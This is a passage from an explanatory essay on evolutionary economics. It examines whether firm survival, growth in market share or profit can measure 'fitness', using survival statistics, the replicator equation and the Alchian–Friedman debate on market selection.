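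Godfrey-Smith, who treated culling as only part of natural selection, calls selection without reproduction "a pale analogue of the Darwinian process". One reason is that it runs out of variety. *Overlapping attempts to falsify and Darwinize the Gaia hypothesis* (2025) points out that when nothing copies itself with new variations, selection may only be able to sort the initial variety, which can only shrink. *The evolution of Gaia(s)* (2025) adds that sorting explains why the survivors have durable traits, but not why anything would tend to acquire them.

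Industries get more variety than an imagined population of biospheres would, because founders start new firms and managers change old ones. Differences in survival then determine which of these new firms and changes remain. But "survival of the fittest" does not explain where an industry's inventions came from, because it leaves out the people who made them.

### Estimating a death rate

To compare firms by survival, researchers need more than a list of the dead. They usually estimate a hazard rate, λ, which is the chance per unit of time that a firm still alive will die. If the rate is constant, the estimate is a simple fraction:

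λ = number of deaths ÷ total years lived by all firms under observation

Suppose a researcher has records of five firms. Three closed after two, four and nine years, and the other two are still trading after ten and six years. Together the firms have traded for 2 + 4 + 9 + 10 + 6 = 31 years, so λ is 3 closures divided by 31 years, or about 0.097 a year. The half-life, the time by which half of a group will have closed, is ln 2 divided by λ, or about 7.2 years.

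The two living firms are "censored", which means that the researcher knows only their minimum lifespans. Leaving them out because their lifespans are incomplete would remove the firms that lasted. The other three lived only 15 years in total, which would put λ at 0.2 and the half-life at 3.5 years.

A second method, the Kaplan–Meier estimator, does not assume a constant rate. It works out the share of firms that got through each moment at which one died, and multiplies the shares together:

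S(t) = Π (1 − Dᵢ/Nᵢ)

S(t) is the estimated chance of surviving beyond time t, Dᵢ is the number of firms that died at age i, Nᵢ is the number still under observation just before that age, and the product runs over all ages up to t. In the example, four of five firms got past year two, and three of those four got past year four. The younger survivor left the count at year six, so only two firms remained when one closed in year nine. The estimated chance of lasting more than nine years is 4/5 × 3/4 × 1/2, or 30%.

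Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues (2015), in *The mortality of companies*, applied both methods to 26,561 companies listed on North American stock markets between 1950 and 2009. Counting only companies that were born and died within a window of observation gave a half-life of about 7 years. Once they included the censored companies, the constant-rate method gave 11.9 years and Kaplan–Meier gave 10.5. They put the half-life at about a decade. Few companies in the database died before 1975, which suggests that its compilers missed some early deaths, but leaving out those years changed the estimates by less than two years.

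### What age reveals about fitness

Death rates are a fair way to compare any two groups of firms, such as those with and without a given practice, if the groups are otherwise alike, but often they are not. Daepp and colleagues found that companies that were larger at birth lived longer, so a practice common among large companies will seem to help firms survive whether or not it does.

A long life can be good evidence that a firm is sturdy, even if no firm ever improves. Suppose 1,000 new firms include 500 fragile ones, each with a 20% chance of closing each year, and 500 sturdy ones, each with a 5% chance. In the first year, 12.5% of all the firms close. After ten years, about 54 fragile firms and 299 sturdy ones remain, so sturdy firms make up 85% of the survivors and the yearly closure rate has fallen to 7.3%.

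New American businesses follow roughly this pattern. In US Census Bureau records of employers from the 1990s, 66% of new firms were still open after two years, 49.6% after four and 39.5% after six. That means about 19% closed per year in the first two years, 13% in the next two and 11% in the two after that. Sociologists call the high early rate the "liability of newness". The rate may fall because of sorting, as in the imagined example, or because young firms learn, and the totals alone are not enough to separate the two effects.

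Among listed companies, by contrast, Daepp and colleagues found a roughly constant death rate at every age, so a company listed for thirty years was about as likely to disappear in the coming year as one listed for ten. The time a company has been listed is therefore a poor predictor of how much longer it will last. One reason may be that companies pass earlier tests before they join the market, since Daepp and colleagues counted a company's age from its first sales report in the database, not from its founding. The constant rate is also an approximation. Fewer companies died in their first few years than it predicts, and the fitted curves are consistent with some companies having extremely long lives.

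### Exit is not always failure

The same study counted a company as dead when it stopped reporting sales. Mergers and acquisitions accounted for 45.1% of deaths, bankruptcy for 4.5% and liquidation for 3.5%. Another 15.2% of the companies had left the stock exchange, and the database listed 28.0% under "other". Mergers outnumbered bankruptcies and liquidations together by more than five to one, although some failures are probably among the delisted and "other" companies. Daepp and colleagues note that such a death does not necessarily mean failure. *On the Mortality of Companies* (2022) also counted takeovers as deaths. It traced 53 companies that had dropped out of the FTSE 100, the index of Britain's largest listed companies, between 1984 and 2021, and their lifetimes ran from 13 to 259 years.

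Some small-business owners close businesses they consider successful. In a 1996 survey, the US Census Bureau asked owners of closed businesses whether the business had been successful when they decided to close it. *Business Success*, a 2001 Bureau working paper, used the survey to model survival separately from success at closure. It covers 12,185 businesses started between 1989 and 1992, of which 3,009 had closed. After weighting, 29.1% of the owners who had closed their business called it successful.

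| Businesses started 1989–1992 | Closed by 1996 | Successful at closure, among those closed |
|---|---|---|
| All | 36.1% | 29.1% |
| No start-up capital | 45.3% | 40.6% |
| Start-up capital of $50,000 or more | 15.0% | 37.9% |
| Owner under 35 | 43.3% | 36.9% |
| Started for personal reasons | 30.1% | 21.5% |

Businesses with no start-up capital and businesses with young owners closed more often than average, but their owners were more likely to call the closed business a success. People who had started a business for personal reasons, such as wanting to be their own boss, closed less often than average, but those who did close were less likely to report success. They may have enjoyed running the business enough to continue until it had completely failed.

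The closure rates in the table are too low, because owners of closed firms were harder to find and less likely to answer the survey. Those who did answer were judging their own closures from memory and had some reason to flatter themselves. Coad (2014), in *Death is not a success*, argues that research on entrepreneurship is biased towards describing exits kindly. He maintains that most exits are unsuccessful and that "death" is a suitable word even when an owner winds up a business to retire. The survey supports his claim about most exits, since about 70% of the owners who closed did not claim success. But counting every exit as a failure would still misclassify about three in ten. That can easily reverse a comparison between two groups of firms, particularly when the misclassified exits are concentrated in one group, as they are with start-up capital.

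One fix is to count only failures. The researcher treats a firm that merges, or closes because its owner retires, as censored, which means its years up to that date count and nothing is assumed about what would have happened later. This works if the firms that left would otherwise have failed at the same rate as those that stayed. But some owners sell because the business is in trouble, and others because it is doing so well that a rival will pay a high price for it. Censoring the troubled firms makes failure look rarer than it was, while censoring the successful ones makes it look more common. The researcher can't tell which error is larger unless the records show why each firm was for sale.

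### Survival is not always success

Gimeno, Folta and colleagues (1997), in *Survival of the fittest?*, asked why some firms survive when others with equal economic performance do not. They proposed that each firm has its own threshold of performance, below which the owner gives up. The threshold depends on what the owner could earn elsewhere, how much satisfaction the business brings, and how hard it would be to change occupation. They tested this model on 1,547 entrepreneurs with new businesses in the United States and found strong support for it. Firms with low thresholds could survive despite comparatively weak results.

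Measuring fitness by survival can rank a weaker firm above a stronger one when their owners have different job prospects. In a hypothetical example, one café earns its owner $40,000 a year and another earns its owner $25,000. The first owner closes because she is a qualified accountant who could earn $60,000 in an office. The second stays open because the only other job he could find pays $20,000. Education may likewise have little effect on survival, even if it makes people better at running a business, because it also gives them better-paid alternatives.

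People other than the owners can also keep a weak organization open. In *Permanently Failing Organizations* (1989), the sociologists Marshall Meyer and Lynne Zucker argued that low performance and long life often go together. Owners want a return on their money, but employees want jobs, suppliers want a customer and townspeople want to keep their factory. As returns fall, the owners lose interest in continuing, while the others have more reason to resist closure. If the others have enough influence, the organization can go on for years without achieving its founders' goals.

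Lenders can also keep a weak firm alive. Economists use the term "zombie firm" for a company that survives without earning enough to pay the interest on its debts. In *Corporate zombies* (2020), Ryan Banerjee and Boris Hofmann of the Bank for International Settlements looked for such firms among listed companies in 14 advanced economies. They counted only those with low stock market valuations, to exclude young companies that were losing money but that investors expected to prosper. By their count, zombies rose from about 4% of companies in the 1980s to about 15% in 2017. About a quarter of the zombies eventually left the market, and about 60% recovered. The recovered firms often relapsed, and they did worse than companies that had never been zombies.

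This doesn't show that 15% of listed companies would have died without cheap credit. Some were in a temporary slump, and some had reserves or patient shareholders. But these firms' earnings did not explain their survival, and a plain count of survivors would rate them as fully fit. Government guarantees and subsidies create the same difficulty. A subsidized firm is fit, in the sense of expected survival, for an environment that contains the subsidy. It may therefore suddenly become unfit, without changing anything it does, when a parliament ends the scheme.

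### Standing still and expanding

Even if we could set aside every friendly exit and every artificial survivor, a death rate would not distinguish among the firms that survive. Suppose two bakeries open in the same year, and twenty years later one still has a single oven while the other has 200 branches. Both are still open, so their survival records are identical. In the earlier three-firm example, A and B tied on survival although A was shrinking and B had tripled its share.

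Daepp and colleagues mention the longest-lived company on record, Kongo Gumi, a Japanese temple builder that reportedly began in 578 and went into liquidation in 2006. Any measure of fitness based on lifespan would rank it above every modern company. But firms like it did not become common in the construction industry, so a historian explaining how construction firms came to be organized as they are would have little reason to start with it.

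This fault is the most serious one for selection explanations, because deaths are only one source of change in a population. If some firms expand and others do not, the make-up of an industry can change greatly in a decade when no firm closes, and a researcher who counted only deaths would find no selection.

### Survival as a precondition

Defenders of survival as a measure of fitness can reply that every other kind of success depends on it, since a closed firm can't increase its sales or earn profits. They may conclude that any definition of fitness must include survival.

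We can write the reply as a sum. Let S(t) be a firm's chance of still trading in year t, and let g(t) be what it achieves that year if it is trading, in whatever unit we care about. Its expected total success is then:

V = Σ S(t) × g(t)

If S(t) is zero from some year onwards, nothing later counts, however large g(t) might have been. If all firms achieve the same amount in each year of life, ranking them by V is the same as ranking them by expected lifespan, so survival is the correct measure. Survival is also a reasonable stand-in where achievements differ only slightly, or where nobody can observe them, as with many charities and clubs.

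Ranking firms by survival and ranking them by achievement can give different results when their achievements differ a good deal. A firm with a 10% chance of closing each year can expect to trade for ten years, and one with a 5% chance for twenty. If the first earns 5 a year and the second earns 2, their expected totals are 50 and 40. Even if survival is a precondition for earning money, a firm has to survive only long enough to earn it, so the first firm can have the higher expected total despite its shorter expected life.

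The reply is strongest when a firm risks ruin. If a firm reinvests everything, a single year that wipes out its capital also wipes out the gains from all the good years before it. A strategy that carries even a small yearly risk of ruin will almost certainly end in ruin if the firm follows it for long enough. A firm that is unlikely to survive therefore can't be called fit for the indefinite future, but this doesn't help us choose between two firms that are both likely to last.

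The precondition also applies only to the thing whose fitness we are measuring. A firm must exist to make a profit, but a routine, such as firm C's method of scheduling work, only needs to survive somewhere, not necessarily in firm C.

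## Is the fittest firm the one that grows fastest?

The bakery with 200 branches in the previous section has grown more than its single-oven neighbour, and most formal evolutionary economics measures fitness by growth. Economists in this tradition usually measure growth in market share, because a firm whose sales rise by 5% in a market that expands by 10% is falling behind its rivals. The measure also covers closures, since a firm that shuts ends with a share of zero.

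### The replicator equation

The standard model is the replicator equation:

ds/dt = s(f − f̄)

Here s is a firm's share of the market, ds/dt is how fast that share changes, f is the firm's growth rate, and f̄ is the average growth rate of all firms, weighted by their shares. A firm that grows at the average rate keeps its share, and one that grows more slowly loses share even if its sales are rising. Because s multiplies the bracket, the change is proportional to the share the firm already has. If two firms grow two percentage points a year faster than average, the one with 10% of the market gains 0.2 percentage points of share in the first year and the one with 1% gains 0.02.

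The equation follows from the definition of a share. Suppose two firms have sizes n₁ and n₂ and grow at rates f₁ and f₂. The first firm's share is s = n₁/(n₁ + n₂), and differentiating gives ds/dt = s(1 − s)(f₁ − f₂). Since f̄ is sf₁ + (1 − s)f₂, this equals s(f₁ − f̄). *Persistence of Bounded Rationality in Financial Markets* (2026) uses this derivation for two types of trader. Neither type has to work out the best course of action, because the better-performing behaviour can expand as other traders imitate it or capital flows towards it.

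To avoid the circularity discussed earlier, f has to depend on something researchers can measure separately from growth. *Productivity, market selection and corporate growth* (Dosi, Moschella and colleagues, 2015) describes a common version in which productivity replaces growth inside the bracket. Firms with above-average productivity should then gain share, and researchers can check whether they do.

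### The Fisher principle

The statistician and geneticist R. A. Fisher wrote in 1930 that the fitness of a species increases at a rate equal to its genetic variance in fitness. Price (1972), in *Fisher's 'fundamental theorem' made clear*, remarked that it had long been a mystery how Fisher derived this and exactly what he meant. Metcalfe (1994), in *Competition, Fisher's Principle and Increasing Returns in the Selection Process*, applied a looser version to competing firms. Economists use the term "Fisher principle" to mean that the average behaviour of a population under selection changes faster when its members differ more.

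In the simplest case every firm has a fixed growth rate. The average growth rate, f̄ = Σ sᵢfᵢ, can then change only because the shares change, so:

df̄/dt = Σ fᵢ × dsᵢ/dt = Σ sᵢfᵢ(fᵢ − f̄) = Σ sᵢfᵢ² − f̄² = Var(f)

The second step substitutes the replicator equation for dsᵢ/dt, and the last two multiply out the bracket and apply the definition of variance. The average growth rate therefore rises at a speed equal to the variance of the growth rates.

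Suppose two firms of equal share grow at 2% and 6% a year. The average is 4%, each firm is two points away from it, and the variance is 0.02², or 0.0004. The average growth rate therefore rises at first by 0.04 percentage points a year. After ten years the faster firm has about 60% of the market and the average has reached 4.4%. After fifty years the faster firm has 88%, the average is 5.5%, and it is rising by less than 0.02 points a year. Selection reduces the differences it depends on. Here it can never take the average above 6%, so any further improvement has to come from a firm that does something new.

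The same algebra works for traits other than growth. Suppose the faster firm makes a unit of output for $90, the slower one makes it for $110, and this difference in cost causes the difference in growth. Each dollar below the average cost then adds 0.2 percentage points of growth. The average cost starts at $100 and falls at a rate of 0.002 times the variance of costs. That variance is 100, so the average falls by about 20 cents in the first year, even though neither firm has cut its costs.

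Fixed growth rates are a strong assumption. *Replicators and Fisher's Fundamental Theorem* shows that when growth rates change over time, the change in their average equals their variance plus the average change in the rates. The average can therefore fall even while selection works exactly as before. For example, if a recession slows both firms by 0.1 points a year, the average growth rate at first falls by 0.06 points a year.

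### Why the more profitable firm may lose share

In the textbook account, lower costs bring higher profits and higher profits bring faster growth, so it doesn't matter much which of the three we measure. But the link between profits and growth depends on what the owners do with the money. Suppose one firm earns 10% a year on its capital and reinvests 30% of its profit, while another earns 6% and reinvests 90%. If reinvested profit is the only source of growth, the first firm grows by 3% a year and the second by 5.4%.

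If the two firms start with equal shares, after a year the more profitable one has 49.4% of the market. The average profit rate, weighted by share, has fallen from 8% to just under 7.98%. Profit helps both firms grow, and the less profitable one is ahead only because its owners take less money out. An economist who knew only the profit rates and the shares might miss this and conclude that competition was working against profitable firms.

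Holm, Andersen and Metcalfe (2016), in *Confounded, augmented and constrained replicator dynamics*, call selection "confounded" when the average of a trait moves in the opposite direction to the trait's own effect on growth. Their procedure for detecting this has five steps, slightly rearranged here:

1. Take one census of the firms before selection and another after it. Divide each firm's later share, s′, by its earlier share, s, to get its relative fitness, w.
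2. Record a trait, z, for every firm, such as its profit rate, and calculate the average of z in each census, weighted by share.
3. Calculate the covariance of w and z. If no firm's own trait has changed, this equals the change in the average, because the second term of the Price equation is zero. It also equals the slope of a regression of w on z, multiplied by the variance of z.
4. Record other traits that might affect growth, and calculate how each one varies with the rest.
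5. Regress w on all the traits together, weighting firms by their earlier shares. The coefficient on each trait is its selection gradient, an estimate of what that trait does for growth when the others stay the same.

With two traits, the change in the average of the first is:

Δz̄₁ = β₁ × Var(z₁) + β₂ × Cov(z₁, z₂)

β₁ and β₂ are the selection gradients. The first term is direct selection on trait 1. The second is selection on trait 2, which also moves trait 1 whenever the two tend to occur together or apart.

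Two firms are too few to separate two traits, so the following table adds firms with the other two combinations of profit and reinvestment.

| Group of firms | Profit rate | Share of profit reinvested | Growth | Opening market share | Relative fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 30% | 3.0% | 40% | 0.986 |
| B | 6% | 90% | 5.4% | 40% | 1.009 |
| C | 10% | 90% | 9.0% | 10% | 1.044 |
| D | 6% | 30% | 1.8% | 10% | 0.975 |

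Groups A and C, the more profitable half of the market, together grow by 4.2%, while B and D grow by 4.7%. In a regression on profit alone, each extra point of profitability would go with 0.12 points less growth. But C outgrows B, which reinvests at the same rate, and A outgrows D. In the regression on both profitability and reinvestment, each extra point of profitability adds 0.6 points of growth. Over the year, direct selection on profitability raises the average profit rate by 0.023 points, but selection on reinvestment lowers it by 0.028 points because the firms that reinvest most tend to be less profitable. The average therefore falls by about 0.005 points.

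Holm and colleagues call this pattern a correlation constraint. Both traits help a firm grow, but firms with more of one tend to have less of the other. Holm and colleagues illustrate a different pattern, the gradient constraint, with wage costs and adaptable staff. A low wage bill and an easily reorganized workforce both help a firm grow faster, but reorganizing costs money because staff need retraining and the firm loses what they knew. Low costs and adaptability might both strongly affect each firm's growth while the industry's average of each stays the same.

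They also simulated this pattern with 100 artificial firms. One trait slowed growth and two others sped it up. When the traits were uncorrelated, the average of the harmful trait fell by 0.38 in a typical run. In a run where it had a correlation of about 0.95 with one of the helpful traits, its average rose by 0.08, although it slowed each firm's growth as much as before. Part of that rise was due to chance. The effects of the two correlated traits almost cancelled out, so a chance correlation with the third trait was enough to make the change positive.

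As with any regression on non-randomized data, a selection gradient shows a trait's effect on growth only if the researcher has measured enough of the relevant traits. An economist who never asked about reinvestment would still get the wrong sign for profit. A firm that enters the market between the two censuses has no opening share to divide by, so the researcher has to deal with it separately. Biologists have used selection gradients since Russell Lande and Stevan Arnold introduced them in 1983, but they still debate the philosophical and statistical objections to the regressions (Svensson 2023).

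### Do productive firms gain share?

Dosi and colleagues ran one of the broadest tests of the replicator equation with productivity, measured as value added per employee, as the trait. The data covered 36,144 manufacturing firms with at least 20 employees: 15,371 in France, 10,428 in the United Kingdom, 7,296 in Germany and 3,049 in the United States, where only publicly traded companies were included. The records ran from 2000 to 2007, except in Germany, where they began in 2001.

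They first split each industry's productivity growth into two parts, as the Price equation does. One part came from firms becoming more productive and the other from employment moving between firms that differed in productivity. In the median industry, the movement between firms accounted for 10% of productivity growth in France, 9% in the United States, 6% in the United Kingdom and −1% in Germany, meaning that jobs there moved slightly towards less productive firms. No industry stood out in every country. In textiles, the movement between firms contributed 57% of productivity growth in France but a negative share in the other three countries.

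Such splits are partly a matter of convention, and *Creative Destruction and the Measurement of Productivity Change* (Metcalfe and Ramlogan, 2006) discusses the ambiguities. This split also used shares of employment, although firms compete mainly for customers. Dosi and colleagues therefore tested the relationship between productivity and growth directly, by regressing each firm's sales growth on its productivity in the same year, its productivity the year before, and its average productivity. They compared firms within the same industry and year to test whether firms that were more productive than their rivals also grew faster.

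| Country | Growth variance explained by productivity | Explained by productivity and fixed differences between firms |
|---|---|---|
| France | 19% | 41% |
| Germany | 18% | 65% |
| United Kingdom | 14% | 40% |
| United States | 15% | 52% |

These figures are medians across industries. Productivity accounts for between a seventh and a fifth of the variation in growth. That share is modest, but *Corporate performances and market selection* (Secchi and colleagues, 2010), an earlier study of French and Italian industry, put it lower, at roughly 3% to 5%. The later method includes the effect of a firm's average productivity in productivity's share, while the earlier one attributed that effect to unexplained differences between firms. Averaging growth and productivity over periods of about four years, to smooth out good and bad years, gave similar shares, about 10% in France and the United Kingdom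 and 15% in Germany and the United States.

A firm's sales grew by about 0.2% more for every 1% of extra productivity in the same year, and about 0.2% less for every 1% in the year before. The two effects cancel for a firm whose productivity is high but steady. When Dosi and colleagues separated the level of productivity from its change, the change explained nearly everything and the level almost nothing. A firm that had been more productive than its rivals for years did not gain on them unless it was still improving. This contradicts the usual form of the replicator equation, in which a lasting advantage brings a lasting gain in share.

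Even the effect of improvement may be overstated. If a firm wins a large order and fills it with its existing staff, its sales and value added per employee both jump, but the order caused the productivity gain. Dosi and colleagues concluded that past growth did not predict later productivity, but their check doesn't rule out growth raising productivity within the same year. They accept that feedback and omitted variables would probably make productivity's effect on growth look stronger than it is, so the percentages above are better read as upper limits.

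Later work has qualified the earlier findings. Yang, Cozzarin and Heinrich (2025), in *Productivity dispersion and firm growth in Canada*, used Canadian corporate tax records and found that growth in fixed assets rose with labour productivity up to a point and then fell. On such a curve, firms in the middle grow fastest, so average growth falls when more firms are near the extremes. They estimate that a 1% increase in the dispersion of productivity reduces an industry's growth rate by 0.06 percentage points. A researcher who fitted a straight line to such data could miss the relationship. In their 2014 draft, Holm and colleagues proposed adding a squared term to the regression to show whether firms near the average do better than those at either end.

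A firm's size depends on how well its technology scales as well as on its efficiency. *Scalable versus Productive Technologies* reports that productivity rises with a firm's revenue up to the 90th percentile and drops sharply among the very largest firms. Returns to scale, meaning how much output increases when a firm increases all its inputs together, continue to rise. Differences in returns to scale account for about two thirds of the variation in firm size within industries, and differences in productivity account for the rest. Scalability is therefore a second trait to include when estimating selection gradients, and an economist who leaves it out will misjudge the gradient on productivity.

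### Small effects over many years

A low share of variance explained means that a particular firm's growth can't be predicted very well from its productivity, but it doesn't by itself show that selection is weak. Suppose that half the firms in a large industry have a lasting advantage of one percentage point of growth a year, while luck varies every firm's yearly growth with a standard deviation of 20 points, about the spread that Dosi and colleagues found within French industries. The advantage explains less than a tenth of 1% of the variance in yearly growth and could easily go undetected in a study covering eight years. But luck nearly cancels out across a large group, so if the firms with the advantage start with half the market, they will have about 62% of it after fifty years.

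Kondziella (2026), in *Recent Changes in Firm Dynamics and the Nature of Rising Firm-Size Dispersion*, describes a slow process of this sort in Sweden, where firms became more unequal in size between 1997 and 2017. Most of the increase was among firms of the same age, and it was concentrated in older firms. In Kondziella's model, a widening gap in permanent productivity reproduces this pattern, but lower expansion costs or higher barriers to entry do not. The result depends on the model, but it suggests that lasting differences in productivity affect growth.

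*Systematic Differences and Random Rates* offers a way to reconcile lasting differences between firms with random growth. It starts from Gibrat's law, the observation that a firm's percentage growth is, on average, unrelated to its size. In the paper's model, firms with lower costs take a larger share of the market, but not all of it, because selling more would lower the price of everything they sell. Growth depends systematically on cost only while an industry is young. Once market shares have settled, the firm with the lowest costs is the largest, but its growth is as random as any other firm's.

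A textbook example shows that a less efficient firm can grow faster than a more efficient one. Two firms sell the same product at a price of 100 minus their combined output, and each chooses the output that maximizes its profit given what the other produces. If their unit costs are 20 and 40, the lower-cost firm has 71% of the market and the higher-cost firm has 29%. These shares can hold indefinitely, in which case each firm has a relative fitness of exactly 1. If the second firm then cuts its cost to 30, its share rises to 40%, which gives it a relative fitness of 1.4. It is now the "fittest" firm in the market although its costs are still higher. This matches the finding by Dosi and colleagues that growth went with changes in productivity but not with its level. It also means that growth can fail to reveal a firm's advantage once that advantage has turned into market share.

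### How to draw the market

Dosi and colleagues have a different explanation for their result. They compared all the firms in a broad industry, such as motor vehicles, but a Fiat 500 doesn't compete with an Audi A4, and neither competes with a Ferrari. Even if Ferrari's value added per employee is higher than Fiat's, there is no reason to expect Ferrari to take Fiat's customers. A productivity gain may still help each company against its close rivals, which would explain why changes in productivity mattered more than levels.

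*Replicator dynamics in value chains* (Cantner, Savin and Vannuccini, 2019) reviews evidence that gives this some support. Metcalfe and Calderini (2000) tried to measure the speed of selection in the Italian steel industry and found no convincing sign that the replicator equation held. Studies of German manufacturing gave weak and inconsistent results. The exception was a study by Cantner and others (2012) of a much narrower market, compact cars in Germany. It measured fitness as a car's quality relative to its price, using four product characteristics, and found fairly strong evidence that cars offering more quality for their price gained share. Both the market and the trait differed from those in the broader studies, so it isn't clear which explains the stronger result.

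Even when a market is well defined, a firm's growth may depend on another firm's fitness. Cantner and colleagues model suppliers with long-term ties to the manufacturers they sell to. A mediocre maker of car seats whose only customer is doing well has to expand with it, while a better maker shrinks along with its own failing customer. In the model, the weaker supplier gains market share for as long as the partnerships last, and selection among suppliers returns once manufacturers can switch. The simulations assume that a supplier's output follows its customer's exactly, but they give a reason for caution about ranking suppliers by growth.

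How the market is defined can also reverse a firm's ranking. Suppose a company's yearly film camera sales fall from 100,000 to 60,000 while total film camera sales fall from 500,000 to 200,000. Its share rises from 20% to 30%, so its relative fitness is 1.5. But if total sales of all types of camera rise from 1 million to 1.2 million over the same period, the company's share of that market falls from 10% to 5%, and its relative fitness is 0.5. Both figures are correct. The first compares the company with other makers of film cameras, and the second is more useful for tracing how a new technology replaces an old one.

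The example also shows that the replicator equation leaves out absolute growth. Only the difference between f and f̄ affects a firm's share, so a market in which every firm shrinks can produce the same shares as one in which every firm grows. The company above is the fittest in its trade even though it has lost 40% of its customers. To predict whether a kind of firm will still exist in twenty years, we also need its absolute growth rate.

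### Growth is not reproduction

Biologists usually measure fitness by counting offspring, and a firm that doubles its sales is still one firm. That doesn't rule out selection, because selection can work without offspring, and a growing firm makes more copies of its routines.

Growth still differs from reproduction partly in how it spreads risk. A chain of ten shops and ten independent shops can have the same market share, but a single bad loan can close the whole chain. Market share therefore doesn't show how many separate accidents it would take to eliminate a practice.

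The other difference is that growth can change the thing that grows. Economists speak of a "Penrose effect" when an expanding organization becomes so hard to manage that its efficiency falls. Suppose a bank that checks borrowers carefully gains customers as a result, triples its staff to serve them, and then checks less carefully. The bank's share has tripled, but careful lending has not spread. Someone who looked only at the shares would conclude that it had. In the Price equation, the loss of care appears in the second term, as change within a member.

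### Growth that a firm buys

A firm can also gain share without winning customers from its rivals. In the earlier three-firm example, B could have gained part of its share by taking over C. Adding the two firms' opening shares together is the right way to measure competition for customers, but it hides any change that occurs if the buyer imposes its own methods on the plants it acquired. In a study of how a practice spreads, that change may be the most important event of the period.

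Selling at a loss is harder to correct for, because the customers are real. Imagine a delivery company that charges $8 for an order that costs it $10 to fulfil. The low price attracts 10 million orders in the first year, 20 million in the second and 40 million in the third, so the company loses $20 million, $40 million and $80 million. An investment of $140 million covers these losses. If its rivals' sales are flat, a census at the end of the third year will rank it the fittest firm in the market by a wide margin. In the fourth year it must raise its price, cut its costs or find another investor.

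Its growth so far is realized fitness, in an environment where investors pay a fifth of the cost of every order. How it will do without them depends on what happens to that cost. It might fall to $7 as the company fills its vans, in which case the losses were a sensible investment, or it might stay at $10. Nobody can tell these two cases apart from market share alone, but seeing the company's accounts would help.

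## Does competition select the most profitable firms?

The delivery company at the end of the previous section could grow at a loss only while investors paid for it. Most firms eventually have to cover their costs. Many economists have gone further and argued that competition leaves only firms that act as if they maximized profit, a claim known as the market selection hypothesis. Textbook models assume that firms maximize profit, yet few managers do the calculations in the textbooks. If competition removes firms that stray far from the most profitable policy, the models can still describe how the surviving firms behave, even though they misdescribe how managers make decisions.

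### Positive profit and maximum profit

*Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (Alchian, 1950), which started the modern debate, does not claim that competition selects the most profitable firms. It argues that a manager who faces uncertainty can't follow an instruction to maximize profit. Suppose one project is equally likely to earn 60 or lose 20, and another is equally likely to earn 10 or 20. The first has the higher average, 20 against 15, but it may turn out much worse. The manager can prefer one spread of outcomes to the other, but neither is "the maximum".

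Alchian therefore focused on firms' results rather than their managers' intentions. Firms that make a profit survive and those that lose money disappear, whatever they were trying to do. The standard is also relative, so a firm that makes little effort can still win if its competitors do even less.

In his illustration, thousands of travellers leave Chicago on roads they pick at random, and only one road has gasoline stations. An economist who knows which road it is can predict where the traffic will be, even though the travellers can't. The same reasoning applies to wages. Suppose wages rise and every employer says he hasn't adjusted his workforce. Firms that already used less labour per machine now have lower costs than their rivals, so they are more likely to survive, and the industry's average use of labour falls. In the Price equation, the covariance term accounts for this whole change.

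Alchian also warned against treating a firm's long life as proof of skill. He borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the two players are level again. About a hundred pairs would still be playing after ten years, and about a dozen after a thousand, because the chance of still being in play shrinks only with the square root of time. A company that has traded for a century may therefore owe its age to luck, and we can't tell whether it does without knowing how many companies started at the same time.

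### From surviving to maximizing

Tokumaru's *Innovation and Organization* traces how other economists soon turned Alchian's condition for survival into a description of the surviving firms. Stephen Enke argued in 1951 that under active competition, only firms that had almost or completely optimized would last in the long run. Milton Friedman gave the argument its best-known form in 1953. He wrote that a firm's decisions may come from habit or chance, but when they happen to match those of an informed maximizer, the firm prospers and gains the means to expand. When they don't, it tends to lose resources. Friedman concluded that economists may assume that firms maximize their expected returns, because the assumption roughly summarizes the conditions for survival.

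Friedman's conclusion does not follow from Alchian's premise. Suppose three bakeries can make a loaf for $3.00, $3.20 and $3.50, in a town where a loaf sells for $4. All three make a profit, so they all survive. If the lowest-cost bakery expands until the price falls to $3.10, the other two lose money on every loaf and eventually close. The survivor has the lowest costs of the three, but competition can select only from the methods that firms use, and a method nobody has tried might make a loaf for $2.80.

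Even eliminating the two costlier bakeries required several extra premises. The cheapest bakery had to keep its method, use its profits to expand and do so without raising its costs, and the market could not change in a way that favoured a different method. Tokumaru attributes the premise about reinvestment to Alchian, but Alchian's paper doesn't mention it. The premise fits Friedman's version better, since Friedman says that successful firms acquire the resources to grow.

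### Objections from Penrose and Winter

Edith Penrose attacked the premises about behaviour and the environment in 1952. Alchian's simplest model lets firms act at random, and she replied that without motives we can't assume the kind of competition that eliminates badly adapted firms. Tokumaru adds that selection takes time, so a firm that behaves differently every month can't succeed or fail because of how it behaves. For selection to work, something has to keep a firm's behaviour consistent, as genes do for an organism.

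Penrose also argued that the environment changes as firms adapt to it. Firms that dislike uncertainty try to change the conditions that cause it, for instance by signing long contracts or buying a supplier. These steps change conditions for rivals, who respond in turn. Penrose thought economists knew too little about these reactions to predict which firms would survive.

Penrose also objected to biological analogies on moral grounds. According to Levallois, in *Why were biological analogies in economics “a bad thing”?*, she believed that they made the growth of firms seem natural, even inevitable, and drew attention away from human decisions and public policy. She quoted John D. Rockefeller, who likened the growth of a large business to breeding a splendid rose by sacrificing the buds around it. Her worry applies to any measure of fitness, because readers can easily mistake a report that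 a firm survived for praise of the firm. Levallois adds that she became less critical later in life and welcomed the spread of evolutionary thinking in economics.

In 1964, Sidney Winter took up Penrose's point about consistency. He distinguished a firm's rule from the action it produces on a given day, and argued that selection works only if rules persist. He then granted Friedman's premise about reinvestment. In his model, profitable firms grow, firms that lose money shrink, and firms that break even stay the same size. Firms stop growing or shrinking when every remaining firm breaks even.

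The firms that survive don't necessarily maximize profit. One baker might calculate her most profitable output every morning, while another always bakes 1,000 loaves because his father did. If 1,000 happens to be the most profitable output at current prices, the two earn the same and competition doesn't favor either. If flour then becomes more expensive and the most profitable output falls to 700, the second baker starts to lose money. But he survives if flour becomes cheap again before his savings run out. Friedman's conclusion therefore holds only if conditions change enough to make a bad rule unprofitable and then stay that way long enough to bankrupt the firms that follow it.

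Winter raised two more difficulties. New firms with poor rules may keep entering the industry, and growing firms can change the prices that made them profitable. Holm and colleagues give an example of the second, in which a firm must offer higher wages to attract more staff, so its growth raises its costs.

Later simulations also contradicted Friedman. In a 1986 model by Ulrich Witt, which Tokumaru summarizes, firms that maximized profit earned the most but were less likely to survive than firms that followed adaptive rules. The maximizers operated at almost exactly the best scale for the demand they expected, which left them little margin when demand changed.

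### How maximizing dividends leads to failure

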